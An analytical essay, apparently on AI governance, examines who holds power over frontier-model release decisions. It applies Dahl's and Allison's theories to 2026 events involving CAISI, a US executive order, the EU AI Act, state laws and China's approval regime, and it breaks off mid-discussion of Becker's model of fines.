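# Sources of power of AI safety regulators and developers in decisions to release frontier models

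## Who takes part in a release decision, and what counts as power over it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. For each finished model, the developer has to make a release decision about whether to make the model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. Governments may want officials to test the model first, or may want the release delayed, limited to some customers or reversed.

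Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a body with general gatekeeping power over frontier models, meaning the power to keep a product off the market until the body approves it, as medicines agencies can with drugs. Officials still get involved in release decisions. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages, with customer-by-customer approval of access. Whether this request was also an exercise of power depends on how we define power and on what OpenAI already planned to do, which outsiders rarely know.

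### The steps of a release

After training a model, the developer usually deploys it internally first, and employees may use it to write code or run experiments before any customer sees it. Public authorities have the least influence at this stage. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment among ten gaps in the British framework. Companies set most of the existing limits themselves. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model and restricted its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring. Anthropic also plans to wait two weeks before using a new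 model in work on later ones.

Outside testing often overlaps with internal use. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given the private evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body, also tests models but has no legal power to make a company share one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. American testing rests on a voluntary framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 but had still not published in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Testers at this step can find and report a danger, but the developer decides what happens next unless some other body has the power to step in.

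In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group of approved users first and widens the group later. The developer normally picks that group, though in the GPT-5.6 request a government tried to influence the choice. General release, when any paying customer can use the model, is sometimes delayed. Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back for four months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*. A month later he wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect harmful requests.

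The last possible step is withdrawal. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access within hours, and an authority with the right powers could order it to. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot cut off access to those copies. Meaningful influence over such open-weight models therefore has to come before release. The Commons committee heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled after wide copying, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

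### Regulators, testing institutes and departments with other jobs

A regulator is a public authority with legal power to make or enforce rules on developers. Examples are the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, and China's Cyberspace Administration. A testing institute evaluates models but cannot order a developer to do anything. AISI is a testing institute, and the Commons committee says it "is not a regulator". CAISI, the American centre for AI standards and testing within the Commerce Department, is also a testing institute. El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU* reports that the government has recently renamed it CAISSI.

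Security and trade departments can affect a release through powers created for other purposes, even where no statute mentions frontier models. A trade department may control exports, and a security agency may defend government networks or handle classified information. A department that uses these powers may have no standing procedure for judging a model's safety.

The committee's proposal for Britain would give these jobs to different bodies. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the result. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, the regulator could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services. Until Parliament passes a law of this kind, Britain has no regulator to do the enforcing, although ministers and AISI can do the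 other two jobs.

### Dahl's test

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), treated power as a relation between two actors rather than a possession. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Obedience alone does not show power, since B might have done the same thing anyway. Dahl gives the example of a man on a street corner who "commands" every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they would have kept right without him. A policeman who gets traffic to turn at a junction where most of it goes straight ahead does have some power over the drivers, because most of them would not otherwise have turned.

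Dahl put a number on this. Let *w* be A's action and *x* the response by B. The amount of power, *M*, is the difference between two probabilities:

*M* = P(*x* if A does *w*) − P(*x* if A does not do *w*)

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays. His professor politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1%, so *M* is zero. The professor then threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, and *M* is 0.98. *M* can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn and the request makes the son go swimming instead. Dahl adds two conditions that are useful in practice: A's action must come before B's response, and the two must be connected in some way.

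In an October 2026 speech, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. OpenAI had already halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so the speech cannot have caused the halt. Even if a developer had stopped a release a week after the speech, that would not show that the minister had power over the decision without evidence that the company had been about to go ahead.

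The test also separates power from formal authority, the recognised right to decide. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) describes how President Kennedy personally ordered the Navy to pull its blockade of Cuba in from 800 miles to 500 during the 1962 missile crisis. The account that Krasner was reviewing suggests that the ships stayed where they were. If so, Kennedy had undisputed authority over the Navy but lacked the power to move the blockade. Conversely, a testing institute has no authority over a launch date, but may change it by reporting a bad enough finding.

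Power is harder to tell from agreement, because an institute may ask for something the developer was going to do anyway. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March. On 20 February a testing institute asks for more time, and the developer releases the model on 31 March, 30 days late. If the company's engineers had told management on 15 February that a filter would not be ready until the end of March, the launch would have slipped without the institute's request. If instead the company had already finished the filter, booked the servers and written the announcement, the institute caused the delay.

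Many cases will fall somewhere in between. If the chance of a 30-day delay was 60% before the request and 90% after it, *M* is 0.3. If management had already settled on a 20-day delay, the institute's power extends only to the other ten days. In each of these cases, an outsider sees only a request followed by a 30-day delay. The delay proves the institute's power only to someone who knows what the company would have done without the request. The people who know that best work for the company and have their own interests in how they describe it.

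Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 is a real counterpart, but reports differ on what was delayed by six weeks. Johnson says it was the model's public release. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), says it was early training of the next model, which moved from November to January, and treats the pause in general release as a separate matter. KTVU, drawing on the Associated Press, also reports a delay in training. The six weeks probably refer to training, since the passage of Amodei's essay that Johnson quotes sets no number of weeks for the release pause, which ends when the classifiers are good enough.

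By Amodei's account, Anthropic chose all of this itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. If his account is accurate, Anthropic was willing, and no authority's power played a part.

### Power that leaves no visible act

That conclusion may be too hasty. The announcement came within a month of midterm elections in which, as Johnson notes, a backlash against AI played a large part, and the leader of the House Democrats had already promised to make AI regulation a priority. A company in that position might slow down partly to head off stricter rules. Carl Friedrich, a German-American political scientist, called this general pattern the rule of anticipated reactions, in which B adjusts its conduct to what it expects A to approve or punish, even if A says nothing. Krasner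 describes government bureaus behaving this way toward a president who is paying them no attention, because a policy that conflicts with his aims may anger him later.

Dahl's test is hard to apply to anticipation, because A does nothing before the response. One repair is to let *w* stand for A's having the power at all, and so compare the developer's conduct now with its conduct in a world where the authority could do nothing to it. This comparison is reasonable but very hard to make. It is also open to abuse, since any cautious act by a company can then be described as hidden government influence. A claim that a developer was anticipating a regulator should therefore be supported by evidence, such as an internal memo or a plan that changed when a bill appeared. The timing of Anthropic's delays is suggestive, but the public accounts contain no such evidence.

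Power can also work by keeping an issue from being raised. In the early 1960s, the American political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized studies of power for looking only at open decisions. They pointed to a second "face" of power, in which prevailing values, institutions and procedures confine decision-making to safe issues. Internal deployment is a likely example. If everyone takes "release" to mean the day customers get access, officials never review or dispute what the model does inside the company before then.

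Debnam objected in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that the idea of a "nondecision" conflates covert control with a more general bias in how institutions work. This objection matters here because developers may have lobbied to keep internal use out of the rules, or legislators who were used to regulating products may not have thought of it. The result suits developers either way, but only lobbying would be an exercise of their power in Dahl's sense.

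### Bargains within governments and companies

A second body of work drops the assumption, made so far, that the authority and the developer are each one actor with one plan. In *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972), Graham Allison and Morton Halperin explained government decisions as the outcome of bargaining among officials who hold different posts. Each official has an organisation's budget, staff and territory to look after, and the school's best-known saying is that where you stand depends on where you sit. The school calls the outcome a "political resultant", a phrase recorded in a Penn State course outline, *Cuban Missile Crisis Essence of Decision discussion*, and it may be something none of the participants wanted.

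Both governments and developers seem likely to be divided over a frontier release. A trade department, a cyber agency and a testing institute can read the same test results and want different things. Within the company, researchers may want another month while sales staff may have promised customers a date. What the developer would have done without outside pressure then depends on an internal argument, and if that argument is close, a mild request from outside may settle it. A government's power over a divided company could therefore be much greater than its formal means suggest.

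Decisions depend on organisations' routines as well as their interests. In Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, which Krasner summarises, the Air Force had no plan for a small strike on the Soviet missiles. It had one for some 500 sorties in support of an invasion, against about 40 known missile sites. It had also classed the missiles as mobile, so it would not promise to hit them all. By the time civilian experts found that the missiles were not mobile, Kennedy had chosen the blockade. Leaders choose from the options that organisations have prepared, and a government with no procedure for a limited release may have to choose between a full release and none.

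Krasner thought the approach misleading because it hides the power of the president, who appoints the heads of departments, decides who has access to him and can shift a task from one agency to another. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy overruled his advisers when they had decided to fire on a Cuban missile base. Officials also don't always take the position their office would suggest. In the same crisis, the Secretary of Defense took a far more peaceful line than the military did. Krasner also worried about democracy, because voters have no reason to punish anyone for policy if the bureaucracy makes it.

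Events in 2026 give his objection some support. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in September President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testing was complete. The British government then raised the matter with the White House. It would be strange to leave the president out of an account of this episode.

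A reply to Krasner can start from his own concessions. He grants that some options never reach the president, that others get only a cursory look, and that a crisis may leave no time to improve on what the bureaucracy offers. He also grants that carrying out a decision is harder to control than making it, as the blockade showed. Bureaucratic independence, he says, depends on presidential attention. A defender of Allison and Halperin can accept that and answer that attention is what a head of government lacks. New models arrive every few weeks, and the disputes about them depend on technical results. Most will be settled below the head of government, but a few, usually the ones that make the news, will not. In any particular case, it helps to find out early whether the head of government was involved.

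Francis Rourke, a political scientist who studied American agencies, traced bureaucratic power to four things, which Ellison (1995) sets out in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*. Every agency has some expertise, meaning control of information and a professional staff, and some support from the groups it serves or from politicians. Strong agencies differ from weak ones in their vitality, which is roughly the staff's enthusiasm for the mission, and in their leadership. Ellison finds the scheme awkward because influence runs in every direction, so Rourke ends up "using influence to explain influence". For instance, Ellison asks whether a fine is more powerful than the threat of one.

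Dahl calls the resources that an actor can draw on the *base* of its power, which has no effect until somebody uses it. Threats and promises are the *means* of using it, and the responses they can bring about are the *scope*. The fine and the threat are two means that draw on one base, and the stronger is whichever changes the company's conduct more. A list of an agency's or a company's resources can therefore support a guess about its power but cannot measure it. Rourke said that there is "no common unit of measurement" for weighing his four sources of power against each other.

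Five such bases matter most in release decisions, and either side may hold them, except that only the state can hold the second:

- Policy position is a body's place in the decision process: when others consult it, whom it reports to and who can overrule it.
- Enforcement powers are legal rights to impose something on an unwilling developer, such as an inspection, a fine, a delay or a recall.
- Financial resources buy the staff, computing and legal advice without which a good position or a strong law goes unused.
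- Dependence is one side's need for something that the other controls, and it grows when the thing matters more or there are fewer alternatives.
- Prestige is the standing that leads others to accept a body's judgement when nothing compels them to.

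## Policy position: who is consulted, who decides and who can overrule

A body's policy position is its place in the decision process, as distinct from its policy stance, which is what it wants the decision to be. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times in June 2026, reports the stance of David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026. He has warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment, whoever runs it. Two other offices might share the stance that testing should be thorough and still compete for position by fighting over which of them gets to do it.

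A body's position has four parts. The first is when it enters the decision. A tester who sees a model before the developer has promised it to customers can ask for changes that would be far too expensive a week before launch. The second is whom the body reports to, since that person sets its tasks and can often replace its head. The third is whether the body may publish, because publishing lets an evaluator reach customers, legislators and other researchers instead of relying on the few people who receive its report. The fourth is who can overrule the body and how easily. A superior may be able to do so with a phone call, while Congress has to pass a new law.

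A body can be strong in one of three roles (being consulted, deciding or overruling) and weak in the others. CAISI, the American testing institute, entered the process early in 2026, but several officials could overrule it.

### CAISI before the order

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and shifted its focus from "safety" to "innovation", according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI have had voluntary agreements with CAISI since 2024, and the Trump administration renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

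These agreements gave CAISI good access to developers' models. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators could test capabilities that the safeguards would normally block. Experts from other agencies could join the work through a task force that CAISI convened.

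CAISI had much less power against its superiors. The Journal reported that White House officials had it take down the announcement of the May agreements while they finished an executive order on the same subject. A few weeks earlier it had lost its new head, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. Accounts of his removal differ. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a Commerce official told Mitchell (2026) that the department had decided to go in another direction, and her sources said that Burns was still being onboarded. The Journal's sources said that he was days into the job when the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. According to the Washington Post, as relayed by Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, the White House acted once it realised where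 he had worked. Burns was gone within a week, and nothing suggests that CAISI had any say in his removal.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order deals with defending computer networks, but Section 3 covers the release of models.

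The section applies to "covered frontier models", which are models whose advanced cyber capabilities pass a threshold on a classified benchmark. The order doesn't state the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models qualify. He has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of the cyber defence agency CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. He doesn't have to consult anyone from the Commerce Department. Because cyber capability is the only criterion, the order would seem to exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

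Developers can ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners" and work with officials to choose those partners. All of these steps are voluntary.

The 30 days end with the release to partners, which in a staged release comes before the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to its first partners on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January at the earliest. The words "up to" also allow a much shorter period. The developer chooses the date of the partner release, and it can use the model internally for as long as it likes before the 30 days begin.

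The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) designed the framework and share the lead. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the science and technology assistant, and the Secretary of Commerce (through the director of NIST). The order does not mention CAISI. It also has no rule for settling disagreements among the three lead departments, so a serious dispute would presumably go to the White House.

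The order also rules out reading Section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. No agency can use the section to overrule a developer, and it has no provision for alarming test results. A company could lawfully release a model the day after learning that it was covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray's client alert *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) is nevertheless subtitled "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications", and it points to the classified benchmarks and the review window as substantial machinery for a voluntary scheme. The firm has a point, but the pressure would have to come from outside the order. A developer that refused access would still have to deal with the same officials on other business, where some of them do have legal powers.

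The government's position was open to negotiation while the order was being drafted. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May would have allowed up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14. The signed order set the limit at 30 days and added the Secretary of Commerce to the consultations. White House officials also worried about the earlier draft's effect on innovation, according to the accounting and consulting firm EY, so some of the cut might have happened without any lobbying.

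### CAISI and the National Cyber Director

The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy for the White House. Its head, Sean Cairncross, gained a great deal from the order. He must be consulted on which models are covered, and the chief of staff acts through him in designing the framework. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had both pushed to give security more weight in evaluating models.

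About a week after the signing, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. The Journal's sources said some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over evaluation. Some were also upset because they thought the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

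There is a security case for the instruction, because a public report that one model is unusually good at breaking into networks could show attackers which model to steal and might reveal part of what the classified benchmark measures. But the instruction was meant to last while the order took effect, and it was still in force, or at least still having an effect, in November. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, describes the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The story dates the first questions from Congress to August, but Senator Budd's office had already raised the matter with Cairncross and the president's science adviser in a letter of 26 June, *CAISI Letter* (2026).

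The centre can still publish general advice, and a partner can publish test scores. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. The same month Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre, and results for about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* names Scale as the source of those results. But the government no longer publishes its own judgements of particular models, which are the publications most likely to embarrass a developer before a launch.

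CAISI also lost ground over the summer. When the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, it named the Commerce Department as a participant but left CAISI out, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason. A Commerce spokesperson told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would serve as acting head. The order includes NIST's director in the consultations on the framework, so CAISI's acting head now had a place in them even though CAISI itself did not.

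By November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which they did not name. Critics of the change fear officials could soften or bury findings to please the tech industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

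I expect an informal reporting line to the White House to increase the centre's influence when the president already wants to act and to reduce it when he does not. Krasner argues that a president controls the bureaucracy partly by deciding who gets access to him, which suggests that a tester who reports to the White House is more likely to be heard there. But if the White House dislikes a finding, an informal line leaves no record of who asked for what.

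In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). If the bill became law, an administration could not abolish the centre without Congress, but it could still replace the director or withhold reports unless the law also prevented that.

On 18 June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a clash between Cairncross and Bessent, his ally on the order. It also reported that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who had not usually handled AI policy, was receptive to Bessent's worries about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector. Wiles's formal role in the framework runs through Cairncross, but in practice Bessent could go to her directly.

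### Why OpenAI defended its tester

In the same month as the publication ban, OpenAI was lobbying for CAISI. It published a policy blueprint that called for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities, and it talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies.

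OpenAI had reasons to want a stronger CAISI. Some body was going to examine its models in any case, and the likely alternative was a group of security agencies with a secret benchmark. Analysts told the Journal that companies might worry about national-security officials judging a model risky and slowing its deployment. CAISI's staff were civilians whom OpenAI had dealt with since 2024, and they could not order the company to do anything. They could also publish their assessments, so if a model did well, OpenAI could cite a public government assessment, which it could not do with a classified one.

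A less self-interested explanation is that OpenAI may think CAISI tests well. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton expressed a similar view when she said that CAISI's expertise complemented Microsoft's own testing. OpenAI's request to give CAISI more responsibilities is some evidence for this explanation, since a company that wanted a harmless tester had no obvious reason to make it stronger. But those responsibilities need not include a power to delay releases. OpenAI's support shows which tester it preferred, but not whether it preferred CAISI for being good at its job, undemanding, or both.

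### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The order gave the departments 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials had arranged to discuss it with companies the next day, which put companies in a better position than the public. The White House does not seem to have published the text since.

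The secrecy also covers individual tests. CBS News reported in September that the standards were confidential and that nobody had to disclose a test's results or even that a developer had taken part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. His statement is evidence that the framework was in use, but it does not show whether the testing affected the release.

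In July, the Greek news site Reporter.gr relayed a CNBC report that the new mechanism could give the White House a decisive say over which companies received the most advanced models before general release. Until then, developers had chosen their early users themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. Under the reported plan, both might need government approval for their lists of early users. A White House official denied that the government approved or rejected releases, telling CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided the timing and extent of their releases.

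The order's text fits either account. It has developers "collaborate with" the government to select trusted partners, which could mean that officials suggest partners or that they reject them. The customer-by-customer approval that the administration had requested for GPT-5.6 is closer to rejecting them. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill to require a licence for each advanced model would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. This claim is hard to reconcile with the official's denial or with the order's ban on licensing. It is the journalists' interpretation of how the government behaves, and the unpublished framework would be the best document for checking it.

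### The developer moves first

A developer is involved in the decision before any public body, because it makes the model. Its staff may have used the model for months before officials get their 30 days, and they know which tests went badly. The developer also proposes the release date and usually writes its own safety framework, which sets out how dangerous a model has to be before the company adds safeguards or holds it back. For risks other than hacking, the June order contains no government threshold to compare with the company's.

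A common opposing view is that whoever has the final say determines the outcome. On this view, a president who can reverse an agency, or an agency that can reverse a company, need not care who acted first, because others who expect to be reversed will give way in advance.

The party that decides last often can only accept or refuse what another party proposes, which limits its power. Suppose an authority wants a release delayed by 40 days, and the developer, which wants no delay, proposes the date. If a refusal would delay the release by 90 days, 50 more than the authority wants, the authority will accept an immediate release, which is only 40 days from what it wants. If a refusal would delay the release by 60 days, only 20 more than the authority wants, it will refuse any delay shorter than 20 days, so the developer has to propose 20. In both cases, the authority would get its 40 days only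 if it could change the proposed date. Political scientists call the proposer's advantage agenda-setting power.

The example assumes that the authority thinks a delay can be too long as well as too short. That seems true of an administration that opens its order by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The example also assumes that the authority knows it wants 40 days, but in practice it has to work that out from tests on a model it has only just received. If the developer knows of a weak safeguard and the testers miss it, the authority may see no reason for any delay. In that case, moving first lets the developer influence the delay the authority wants, as well as the delay it can get.

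This advantage has limits. A developer that hides a problem with one model will meet the same officials over its next one, and they will remember. Outsiders also start testing a model on the day it comes out, so the authority may get a second chance to object with much better information. This helps a lot if the developer runs the model on its own servers, but very little if it has published the weights. Delay also becomes more expensive once the developer has booked servers and announced a date, so it may settle even a weak objection from an official.

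The president can overrule any of the American government offices that competed over testing in 2026. New offices can still gain a role under him. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December his Super Intelligence Force was setting dates with companies for their internal controls. For most releases, though, the public record contains no government decision, only a date that a company chose. The clearest exception is the June order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks, for which the Commerce Department used export controls, a power separate from the testing framework.

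## Enforcement powers: inspecting, fining, delaying and recalling models

Most authorities that deal with frontier models have no power like the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Claude Fable 5. Those with any legal power over developers have one or more of four kinds:

- An information power lets an authority demand documents, test results or access to the model.
- A penalty power lets it fine a developer that has broken a rule.
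- A restriction power lets it limit who can use a model, or have the model withdrawn.
- An approval power, or gatekeeping power, makes a release wait for the authority's consent.

Restriction and approval powers differ mainly in whether customers can use a new model while the authority assesses its safety. If the assessment takes 60 days, customers can use the model during that time under a restriction power but not under an approval power. If the authority has too few staff ever to finish, the model stays on sale under a restriction power and off sale under an approval power. Much of the case for prior approval depends on whether it is worse to leave an unsafe model on sale or to keep a safe one off the market.

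The power to obtain information from developers cannot hold a model back by itself, but the powers to fine, delay and recall are hard to use without it. A regulator that has never seen a developer's test results will struggle to show that a release broke a rule, and a court may overturn a restriction based on guesswork.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to have. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission enforces the duties through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and cover developers wherever they are headquartered, as Stan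 (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Four articles contain most of these powers. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, plus any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and the Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The AI Office can conduct these evaluations when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists.

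Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

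Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer that has intentionally or negligently broken its duties, refused information or supplied misleading information, denied access for an evaluation, or failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The developer has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

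Article 93 therefore gives the Commission less power over a release than the word "recall" suggests. If a developer refuses to withdraw a model, the Act's sanction is a fine, capped at the same level as the fine for withholding a document. Article 101 has no daily penalties like those the EU's Digital Services Act uses against large online platforms. Few large companies would want to defy EU law publicly by ignoring a recall, and the Commission could make a new request and impose a new fine. Even so, a developer willing to pay could keep its model on sale for some time.

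It is also doubtful that the Commission can use these powers before a launch. Article 92 does not say that it can evaluate models before release, though Stan writes that it can. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission can reply that the duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life, including training. It should also know that the model exists, because developers must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the training threshold. But under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which most large American developers signed in 2025, the detailed safety report is due only around the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office may have little time to read it before customers are using the model.

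### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law written for frontier models. Its main duties apply to developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and regularly send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. This last duty is unusual because most of the powers in this section apply only once a model reaches customers.

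The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a developer, including for breaking its own framework. For example, if the framework says that the developer will not release a model above some level of danger without a given safeguard, releasing the model without that safeguard is a violation. This makes the developer's promises enforceable, but the developer can rewrite them without any official's approval, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

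New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments it closely resembles the Californian law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its penalties went up to $10 million and $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing, including the removal of the prohibition. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had rejected a similar prohibition a year earlier when he vetoed SB 1047.

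Illinois' SB 315 appears to take the same approach of disclosure and penalties, with outside audits as its main addition. Officials and the public could learn from an audit that a company had ignored its framework, but the audit would not give anyone the right to hold back a model.

None of these states has an agency that can order a delay. An attorney general might ask a court for an injunction under general consumer-protection law, but that would be slow and uncertain, and the state would have to argue its case to a judge about a model its own officials may never have tested.

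### China's approval system

China regulates generative AI services more than the models behind them. Article 17 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators read this widely enough to cover general chatbots. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration reviews each filing and can decline to register the service, so providers treat registration as permission to launch.

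A February 2024 technical standard for the assessment requires the provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Most of the risks the standard lists concern content, such as incitement against the state, discrimination and invasion of privacy, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

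The approval system can stop a release. The search company Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, after it received approval. Baidu may have spent some of those five months finishing the product, so the approval system may not have caused the whole delay. If a registered service later breaks the rules, the authorities can order the provider to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious.

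The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a developer can use a model internally without registering it. They also don't seem to cover publishing weights abroad, which is a large gap because Chinese developers publish so many open-weight models.

| Law | Information | Penalty | Restriction or recall | Prior approval | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
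| EU AI Act | Documents and access to the model (Articles 91 and 92) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | On request, with a fine for refusal (Article 93) | No | Probably only after launch, and only in the EU |
| California, SB 53 | Published framework and model reports; incident reports, normally within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | No | No | No |
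| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California; incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No | No | No |
| China, 2023 measures | Security assessment and filing | Mostly through other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law | Suspension of the service | Yes, in practice | Yes, for public services in mainland China |

### When a fine costs less than waiting

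A penalty power can still affect a release if the developer fears the fine enough. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of this in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from obeying. For someone who cares only about the average result, the expected penalty is

*expected penalty* = *p* × *f*

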